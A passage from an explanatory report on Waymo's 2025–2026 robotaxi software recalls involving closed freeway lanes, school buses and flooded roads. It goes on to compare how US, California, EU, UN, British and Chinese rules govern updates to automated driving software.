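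On June 17, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) still listed the remedy as under development, but Waymo had started installing it the day before. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also let remote agents do more for a car that had entered a zone by mistake. According to Waymo's filing, freeway driving resumed on June 25, four days before the last car received the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because Waymo restored service in stages.

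### The fault returns in November

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to get past them. Officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed behind with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

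Also on November 6, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through sections that road crews had marked off with cones (Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026)).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened after corrective actions in the spring and despite an earlier restriction. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo continues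 to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed the fix. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and they are rare for a company that provides half a million trips a week. But the 24 entries in the spring and fall filings cluster on particular days: five on April 19, seven on May 18, three on November 5 and three on November 9. Such clusters are expected when many cars run the same policy and meet the same row of cones. The 24 entries may represent ten or fewer separate situations, so the number of cars is a poor measure of how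 common the fault is.

The bunching also makes it hard to tell whether the June update helped. The fall count starts on October 1, so the update may have seemed to work for three months, or Waymo may have begun counting then. Eleven entries in under six weeks is no better than the spring record, but the fleet had grown, freeway service had reached Austin, and Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage.

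### Floods, smoke and gates

Waymo's flood recall was the fastest response, but it still seems to have been incomplete. The same-day restriction of April 20, 2026, which Waymo reported to NHTSA, applied only to faster roads when flooding was likely. On May 11, NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it still had to describe the final remedy. Later that month, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those may have been slow streets that the restriction was not meant to cover.

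Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its robotaxis (Campbell 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). The recall followed one event at a fire scene, so a few months without another would be little evidence that the fix worked.

An earlier Waymo fix appears to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the collisions with gates and chains that Waymo set out to correct in November 2024, and none of Waymo's later recalls described here concerns such barriers. That is weak evidence, since a few minor bumps might not lead to another recall. But this fault would probably be easier to cure than errors around stopped school buses, because a gate is a solid object, any contact with it counts as a failure, and the car has no reason to drive into one. The right response to a stopped school bus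 depends on signals, the law and what the bus is about to do.

### Why the remedies fell short

Four explanations seem plausible, and they don't exclude one another:

| Explanation | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals in the software | Waymo gives this as a cause of the school bus fault and a possible cause of the May freeway entries | The same conflict caused some of the later incidents |
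| Too narrow a definition of the fault | The school bus remedy mainly targeted one cause of illegal passes | Many later passes had other causes |
| Tests that missed variants | The school bus update passed Waymo's validation, and illegal passes continued | A wider set of tests would have caught them |
| Errors outside the driving software | A remote agent gave a wrong answer on January 12 | Missing information about closures contributed to the fall freeway entries |

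A simple model shows why a conflict between goals can survive a fix. Suppose the software drives on when the expected cost of blocking another vehicle is greater than the expected cost of passing the bus:

$$p\,c_{\text{block}} > q\,c_{\text{pass}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, $q$ is the estimated probability that the bus's signals are active, and the two values of $c$ are the penalties for each mistake. Suppose the penalty for passing a bus with active signals is 10 times the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle. The bus's stop arm is out, but a truck half hides the bus, so $q$ is only 0.05. The car then moves if $p$ is above 0.5. It stays put with an old prediction method that gives $p=0.2$, but drives past the bus with a new one that gives $p=0.7$.

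Doubling the model's penalty for passing raises the threshold to 1, which $p$ can't exceed, so the car stays stopped. But if the truck hides a little more of the bus and $q$ falls to 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.4 and the car drives on again. The new weights fix the case that engineers studied but not a similar one. Waymo hasn't published how its software makes this choice, so the model only illustrates a possible mechanism.

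A rule that forbids the car to move while a stop arm may be out would avoid the trade-off. However, the car would still have to recognize the arm, and the rule could leave it stopped in front of an ambulance. The blocked fire crews in San Francisco showed that Waymo had a good reason to build the priority-vehicle feature.

The freeway conflict is similar. An empty lane behind cones can look like the safest place to go if a truck ahead brakes suddenly. Waymo gave construction zones more weight in June, so if the conflict recurred in November, the new weight would have been still too low in some situations. It seems at least as likely that the software failed to recognize the closure, in which case the added weight would not have helped.

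The definition of the fault matters most for school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks about any car that passes a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or that has its stop arm extended. Waymo's recall covers cars that stop or begin to stop and then move again too early. The recall would not cover a car that never slows down because it hasn't recognized the bus.

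The January 12 event matches the recall's description of the behavior exactly, but it had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo's November update had removed. That update was meant to fix cases where a car moved because it might be blocking someone, whereas in January the car made the illegal pass after an agent told it that the bus's signals were off. The update also included other improvements around school buses, so Waymo was not looking only at priority vehicles.

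A narrow definition of the fault fits the freeway incidents much less well. The three cars that entered the closure on US 101 did what the June recall describes, but the traffic break involved moving police vehicles and no construction zone.

Waymo's tests must have missed something in both cases, since the updates passed and the mistakes continued. The school bus fix went from approval to the first cars in six days, which is long enough to run many thousands of simulations but perhaps not to discover which kinds of encounter they leave out. Waymo tested with Austin's buses in December, after the update was already in every car. Koopman would expect an end-to-end learned system to struggle with rare situations that have special rules. But Waymo says the original fault came from an interaction between a new prediction method and an older feature. Such an interaction could also happen in conventional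 software.

Errors outside the driving software probably played a smaller part on freeways. Better information can keep cars away from a highway agency's planned closures, and Waymo improved that information in both April and June. It can't help when officers start a traffic break without notice, or when a crew puts cones in a different lane from the one on the plan. In those cases the car has to recognize what is in front of it.

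### Whether quick fixes make the cars safer

Remote updating lets a developer give one correction to every car, which nobody can do for human drivers. Waymo can update its whole fleet in 12 days and restrict thousands of cars in one day. A good correction should keep working as long as later releases preserve it. By this argument, a fleet that starts out worse than human drivers at some task could soon become much better than them, because each fault would need correcting only once.

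The argument is sound if the correction works. In the school bus case, about 160 days passed between the first known event and the start of March 2026, when Waymo's citation-free period may have begun. Installing the November update took 12 of those days, so even instant delivery would have shortened the delay by less than a tenth.

Suppose each attempt at a fix takes $T$ weeks, from finding the cause to updating the last car, and succeeds with probability $s$. If the attempts are independent, a developer needs $1/s$ of them on average, so the expected time to a working fix is

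$$\frac{T}{s}$$

Waymo's first attempt at a fix took eight weeks from the first known event. If every attempt takes that long and one in three succeeds, the expected time to a working fix is 24 weeks. Instant delivery would cut this to about 19 weeks, while doubling the chance of success would cut it to 12. Better diagnosis and testing would therefore help more than a faster network, even if they added a week or two to each attempt.

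Koopman mainly questions trust in Waymo's fixes. He counts two that failed for school buses and asks why anyone should believe the next announcement that a fault is gone. He also argues that if the fault was new in the fall of 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were a poor guide to how its new software would behave around school buses. He seems to be right about this, since Waymo attributes the behavior to the August release in its filing. The criticism doesn't apply to Waymo's overall crash record, which has stayed good through many releases.

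Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He estimates that Waymo's cars break school bus laws perhaps 10 times as often as people do, while Waymo believes its cars do better than people. Neither gives the numbers needed to check. Koopman also says a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license, but Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, about as much as 8,000 typical Americans, so its total can't be compared with one person's.

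In the same post, Koopman reports that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras are caught again. Waymo's cars share one driving policy, and the company had known about the problem since October, but the cars committed the same violation again in January. In this case, correcting the fleet took longer than correcting an individual driver normally does, although a fix should last longer once it works.

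A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether a few rare failures are acceptable if the cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall. But Waymo could also have kept its service and limited it where the fault was dangerous, as it did within a day for flooded roads and for freeways in May. It kept driving when school buses were running. Stopping at pick-up and drop-off times would have meant fewer rides every school day, and would have been much more disruptive than closing freeways because buses travel on ordinary streets all over a city. Koopman suggests milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or routing the cars away from buses that appear in online tracking apps.

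A developer can also check a fix before lifting such limits. Suppose Waymo's fleet met 400 stopped school buses a week in November 2025 and had been passing 2% of them illegally. About four school weeks would provide 1,500 encounters, and if none involved a violation, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.2%. A fix that had only halved the rate would produce about four illegal passes in the first week, so Waymo could have discovered the shortfall before it filed the recall.

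## What the law requires when the software changes

Under US federal law, Waymo did not need anyone's permission to send out the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. In the European Union, a developer might have needed an approval authority's consent for a similar change, and in China it would generally have needed the government's. The laws differ mainly in who decides whether a new driving policy is a significant change, and in whether anyone outside the company reviews it before the cars start using it.

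| Where | May a developer replace the policy without asking? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Yes | Recall law applies afterwards |
| California | Yes, if roads, speeds, areas and other listed conditions stay the same | New rules adopted April 28, 2026 |
| European Union | Only if the change doesn't affect what the authority approved | In force, for limited uses |
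| UN Regulation 185 | Same approach as the EU | Not in force before late January 2027 |
| Great Britain | Not settled | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | No, for automated driving functions in approved models | In force, but robotaxis mostly run under pilot permits |

### Recall law in the United States

US car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no test of how an automated driving system drives. A developer may not disable required equipment through an update, but it can otherwise replace the driving policy at any time.

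NHTSA's main power is to oversee recalls after vehicles or software have been released. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to tell the agency and the owners, and to repair the defect for free. These duties apply whether a mechanic or a wireless update makes the repair. An update that corrects a defect posing an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury is therefore part of a recall, even if every car installed it overnight, while one that only makes braking smoother is ordinary maintenance.

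The manufacturer has to file a report within five working days of determining that a defect exists. The report describes the defect, the vehicles, the events that led to the determination and the remedy. Because the five days start with that determination, the developer can install a fix before filing the report, as Waymo did with its school bus update. NHTSA can penalize a company that should have recognized a defect sooner, but the developer doesn't need the agency's approval before installing a remedy.

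Recall law developed around parts that break. A badly made axle may crack in a few cars out of a thousand, and courts have asked whether the number of failures is more than trivial. When every car runs the same driving policy, one event can reveal a defect in the whole fleet, as Zoox concluded after one of its robotaxis had trouble at a fire scene. But if a policy handles fallen cones correctly in 49 encounters out of 50, no part is broken, and the developer and the regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the one failure shows a defect or just the limit of what the software can do.

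Developers must also report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. The order doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, because that isn't a crash.

### Bills and guidance in Washington

Congress has considered changing the law. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (*H.R. 7390*) on February 5, 2026. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that an earlier draft would have required manufacturers to submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves.

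PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, says that the bill would require developers to have a safety case for each version of an ADS before sale or import. If "version" means every release, this would be a large change. But Waymo does not sell its cars, and a car already on the road is past the point of sale, so a developer could argue that an update to it needs no new safety case.

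The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it. Developers understandably want to avoid 50 sets of rules. But if the override covered permits like California's, it would replace the regulator that has acted fastest against a faulty release with a safety case that the developer had approved itself.

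A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February. By June, the full committee had passed parts of a larger transport package, but those parts had no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another part of the package, BUILD America 250, covers only commercial automated vehicles, such as trucks.

NHTSA is revising its guidance, which will remain voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules, the agency told a UN working group in October 2026 that possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and improvements made after a system is in service. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

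### California's permit and its seven changes

In California, a developer needs a permit before it can run driverless cars outside a testing program. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the deployment rules, which the state finalized in April 2026. An applicant with ordinary cars must have tested for at least 50,000 autonomous miles and must describe its safety case, including what the rules call "artificial intelligence safety". The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) says the new rules leave those requirements unchanged.

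After that, a developer must apply again, and wait for approval, before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different SAE automation level
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a listed restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The application to the DMV costs $3,275 and normally requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. A new software release is not on the list of changes that require an application, so Waymo could retrain its driving policy and replace it in every car in California without applying. It would need approval to operate for an extra hour at night, even with the same software.

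The list makes some sense because changes to roads and hours are easy to define and are often what makes a harmless fault dangerous, as freeways apparently did with Waymo's trouble in construction zones. But the list would not have covered the August 2025 release, which changed the car's behavior around school buses on streets where it already drove. The DMV can act immediately if a developer deploys functions it didn't disclose in its application. That power might cover an update that gives the car a new ability, but probably not one that changes how the car predicts other people's movements.

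The California DMV had proposed that companies testing driverless cars submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core elements. It dropped this requirement after commenters said that the meaning of "material" was unclear and that documenting every change would be a burden, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV can still request the safety case whenever it wants.

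The first objection is serious for learned policies, because the number of parameters that change is a poor measure of how much the driving changes. The argument about burden is weaker, because the proposed duty was to report a change afterwards, which wouldn't have delayed a fix. The DMV could also have replaced that duty with a much smaller one, such as filing a one-page notice with the release number, what changed and the regressions the developer already knew about.

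The rules require a company to certify that it will update its driving system as necessary to improve safety, and by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. If someone else owns the car, the company must not let it drive itself on public roads until the owner has installed the available updates. This addresses owners who put off a fix, but it also prevents cautious owners from waiting to see whether a new release causes problems.

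### What California can do after a bad release

When a company files a defect report with NHTSA, it has to send the DMV a copy the same day. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. When the DMV investigates, it can demand the software version number of each car involved, which would let it see whether incidents began with a particular release.

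Besides issuing a warning or ordering a complete shutdown, the department can limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person aboard. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The November 2026 freeway order fits this pattern, since Waymo's cars could keep driving on city streets.

To get a restriction lifted, a company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. Although California doesn't check a new driving policy before its first use, this requirement means it does check before the company can return to the roads where an old policy failed. This check is a sensible use of effort because the regulator knows exactly which behavior to test.

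The DMV can also immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. It could apparently have used this power in November to take Waymo's affected cars off all California roads, because the recall over closed freeway lanes had no remedy yet. It issued a narrower order instead, which kept the service running. But the threat of suspension may give companies a reason to finish a fix before they admit to a defect, which would leave the public and the regulator uninformed for longer.

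### Approval before sale in Europe

In the European system, called type approval, a national authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this system to cars that drive themselves without supervision within a set area, on a set route or in a parking facility. The authority or a technical service working for it assesses the manufacturer's documents, safety management and test results. Each member state can still decide whether and where approved cars may carry passengers.

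The EU approval does not yet allow large fleets in most cases, because it is limited to 1,500 new registrations of each vehicle type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. In March 2026 the EU lifted the limit for automated parking only, as *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes. Waymo reportedly wants to add about 16,000 cars in little more than a year. At 1,500 a year, adding that many cars of one type would take over 10 years.

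UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new vehicles, governs software updates after a vehicle is approved. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for three years, for its software update management system. For each update, it must check whether the new software affects anything that an authority has approved. If so, it must obtain an extension of the approval or a new one before sending the update to the cars. If not, it records its reasons and can send the update. The regulation also requires protection against tampering and a way to restore the old software or make the car safe if an update fails.

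The authority can identify the approved software by a number stored in the car, which for driving systems under the EU regulation is the R2022/1426SWIN. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer has to change such a number only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two different driving policies could therefore have the same number if the manufacturer judged that the second did not affect the approval.

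It is easy to judge whether a new color on the dashboard display changes the approved characteristics, but hard to judge whether a retrained driving policy does. The policy is plainly relevant software, because the whole automated driving system has been through approval. But a manufacturer could argue that a slightly better response to traffic cones leaves the approved characteristics unchanged. To dispute that, an authority would need enough information to know that the update existed.

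An update can also make a car less safe in some situations and still meet the standard. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* risk that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service and situations. A release could halve the total risk but be worse around pedestrians at night, and its risk could still not count as unreasonable. The regulation's specific performance requirements may rule out such a release, but only if one of them covers that situation.

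### The new UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to prevent fragmented national rules and build public trust. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but is also meant for other countries, including the United States and China, which would have to write it into their own law.

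Neither Regulation 185 nor the global text has yet changed what a developer must do. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States told the forum it intended to publish the global text for public comment.

The rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, make a safety case and report on how their cars perform in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft global text required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that it set no quantitative performance limits. That flexibility suits a technology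 whose design keeps changing, but it also means that two national authorities could reach different decisions about the same regression.

Reports from cars in service could make up for some of this if they cover more than crashes. The European Commission has tested measures of risky driving on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A sudden change in such a measure after an update could give an authority early warning of a problem, but distance would not reveal the error of a car that drives down a closed lane while keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

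### Rules for software that learns

Regulators have only begun to address learned driving policies specifically. California asks that the safety case cover AI safety because machine learning carries its own risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark. The EU regulation defines a driving system as hardware and software, which covers both neural networks and hand-written rules.

The Netherlands made one of two quite different proposals to the UN in October 2026, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs. It proposed that authorities assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, training, testing and control of changes. A manufacturer that does this soundly would not need a new approval for each updated model. Fixes could then reach cars quickly, which suits driving software that changes every few weeks better than repeated full approvals would. But Waymo has an orderly release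 process, which outside auditors have examined, and the August 2025 release still went through it.

Japan pointed out that people have little insight into how end-to-end systems make decisions, which makes it hard to reproduce a failure or find the cause of a crash. It proposed listing the problems, then discussing special requirements, then amending the rules. That will probably take years, and in the meantime authorities will have to decide whether one retrained model is "the same" as another under rules that don't define sameness for neural networks.

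### Great Britain and China

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company, called the authorized self-driving entity, responsible for how a car drives. The car must be able to travel safely and legally by itself, and the company must ensure that it still can for as long as it is in use. The Act requires safety principles intended to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the EU's comparison with manual driving, because careful and competent drivers cause fewer crashes than drivers in general.

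The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how companies must handle updates. The government plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, and brought forward a separate permit scheme so that pilot passenger services could start sooner. Once the system is running, the authorities will be able to change, suspend or withdraw an authorization. A company that released an update that made its cars drive worse would then be breaching a continuing duty, whether or not it had needed permission for the update.

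China has the strictest rule on paper. Its industry ministry said in 2021 that manufacturers may not add or update automated driving functions wirelessly without approval. A February 2025 notice from the ministry and the market regulator requires manufacturers to file wireless updates with the ministry before sending them. If an update removes a defect, the manufacturer must also treat it as a recall, so it can't quietly fix a dangerous fault and call it an upgrade.

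These rules are written for manufacturers of approved production models. Robotaxi services such as Baidu's Apollo Go have operated largely under pilot and city permits, whose conditions vary, so the national rule doesn't determine what Baidu must file when it replaces its driving policy. China told the UN forum that its planned national rule for automated driving builds on the draft global text and has more detailed provisions.

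### Rules for remote helpers

An update can also change when a car sends a request to remote staff and how it uses their reply, so the rules for those staff affect how dangerous a new release can be. California's DMV first wanted both remote drivers and remote assistants to hold a special permit, but its final rules require one only for remote drivers, while assistants need an ordinary driver's license (Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). The department accepted the industry's argument that assistants don't drive, and said that permits would be a burden because such staff often change jobs.

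California's rules on emergencies seem more useful than a license, which would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that someone will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the 2025 power cut, one San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes. If an official marks an area as off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

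The EU regulation doesn't allow a remote operator to drive the car. After an emergency stop, the operator may only ask the car to move itself, at up to 6 km/h (just under 4 mph). Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph would break this rule, while Waymo's 2 mph tool might be acceptable if the car's own system controls the movement.

No US federal rule limits how slow or wrong remote advice can be, although Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards. At the UN, Britain has suggested considering requirements for what a car must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. Such a rule would have applied to the cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, and developers could test each software release against it.

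### One retrained policy under two systems

Suppose a developer retrains its driving software to recognize fallen traffic cones. The new release handles them well but yields less reliably to pedestrians at unlit crossings, and the developer's tests don't detect this.

| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | The developer files nothing if the seven listed conditions are unchanged | The developer decides whether the change affects its approval, and if so an authority reviews it |
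| First weeks in service | Police notices, complaints and crash reports | Monitoring by the developer and reports to the authority |
| Once a pattern is clear | The DMV can restrict night driving and NHTSA can seek a recall | The authority can require a correction or withdraw the approval |

In California, the first warning of a problem would come from incidents on the road. If the fleet fails to yield 16 times a week and a police officer sees one failure in 50, the first notice will arrive after about three weeks on average, when the cars have already failed to yield about 50 times. One notice may look like an isolated mistake, so the DMV might need several before it asks for version numbers and finds that every notice involves the new release.

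In the EU, everything depends on the developer's first decision. If it concludes that better cone recognition doesn't affect the approval, the release goes out just as it would in California. If it asks for an extension, the authority has a chance to find the fault. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant scenarios, the new release is worse in 30 of them, and the authority runs 200 chosen at random. The chance that it misses all 30 is approximately

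$$\left(1-\frac{200}{10{,}000}\right)^{30}=0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

With 1,000 scenarios, the chance of missing them all falls to about 4%. The authority would also have to run the old release on the same scenarios to tell regressions from old failures. An authority that only reads the developer's test reports would not find the fault, because those tests missed it.

### The price of waiting and the price of not waiting

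Prior approval protects people from a bad release, but it also keeps the old faults on the road while the authority decides. Suppose approval takes $D$ weeks and the new release would prevent $f$ dangerous events a week. The release has a probability $q$ of containing a serious regression, which the authority would catch with probability $c$. If it reached the fleet, the regression would cause $r$ dangerous events a week for $L$ weeks before anyone stopped it. Approval prevents more events than it causes when

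$$D f < q\,c\,r\,L$$

Suppose a release would prevent eight events a week, one release in five has a serious regression, and the authority catches half of those regressions before release. Each regression that is released causes 16 events a week for 10 weeks. Approval then prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 16 × 10 = 16 events per release, while each week of delay allows eight, so approval is worthwhile if it takes less than two weeks. If better monitoring would catch a regression in two weeks instead of 10, approval would have to take less than three days.

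The numbers are invented and weight all events as equally harmful, but they explain much of the disagreement. Developers tend to stress the faults an update would fix and the benefit of reaching every car within days. Critics such as Koopman point to fixes that failed and ask why the public should be exposed to the risk while a company finds out whether a fix works. Both can be right about different releases. An authority that takes months to review a release would do harm by delaying a sound correction for school buses. It would have done good by delaying the release that caused the problem, if it had tested the new predictions around a stopped bus, which Waymo's engineers apparently had not done well enough.

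A developer can avoid much of the harm from waiting for approval by limiting where its cars drive in the meantime. In the example, if restrictions reduced the old release's dangerous events to the point where the update would prevent only one more a week, approval could take up to 16 weeks before it did more harm than good. Waymo's freeway ban works roughly this way. Its cars stay off freeways while the company prepares its case, so riders lose time during a careful review, but nobody is exposed to the old fault.

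A good rule would therefore depend on the type of change. A developer should be free to restrict its cars or restore an earlier release immediately, and to send an urgent correction if it tells the regulator the same day. It should need approval to lift a restriction that followed a failure. Routine releases could require a short notice and an independent test of a few critical behaviors, such as stopping for school buses and yielding to pedestrians, which could take a day or two. None of the systems described here fully matches this rule. California comes close on restrictions but doesn't require notice of a new release. The EU can review a release in advance but relies on the developer to say when a review is needed.
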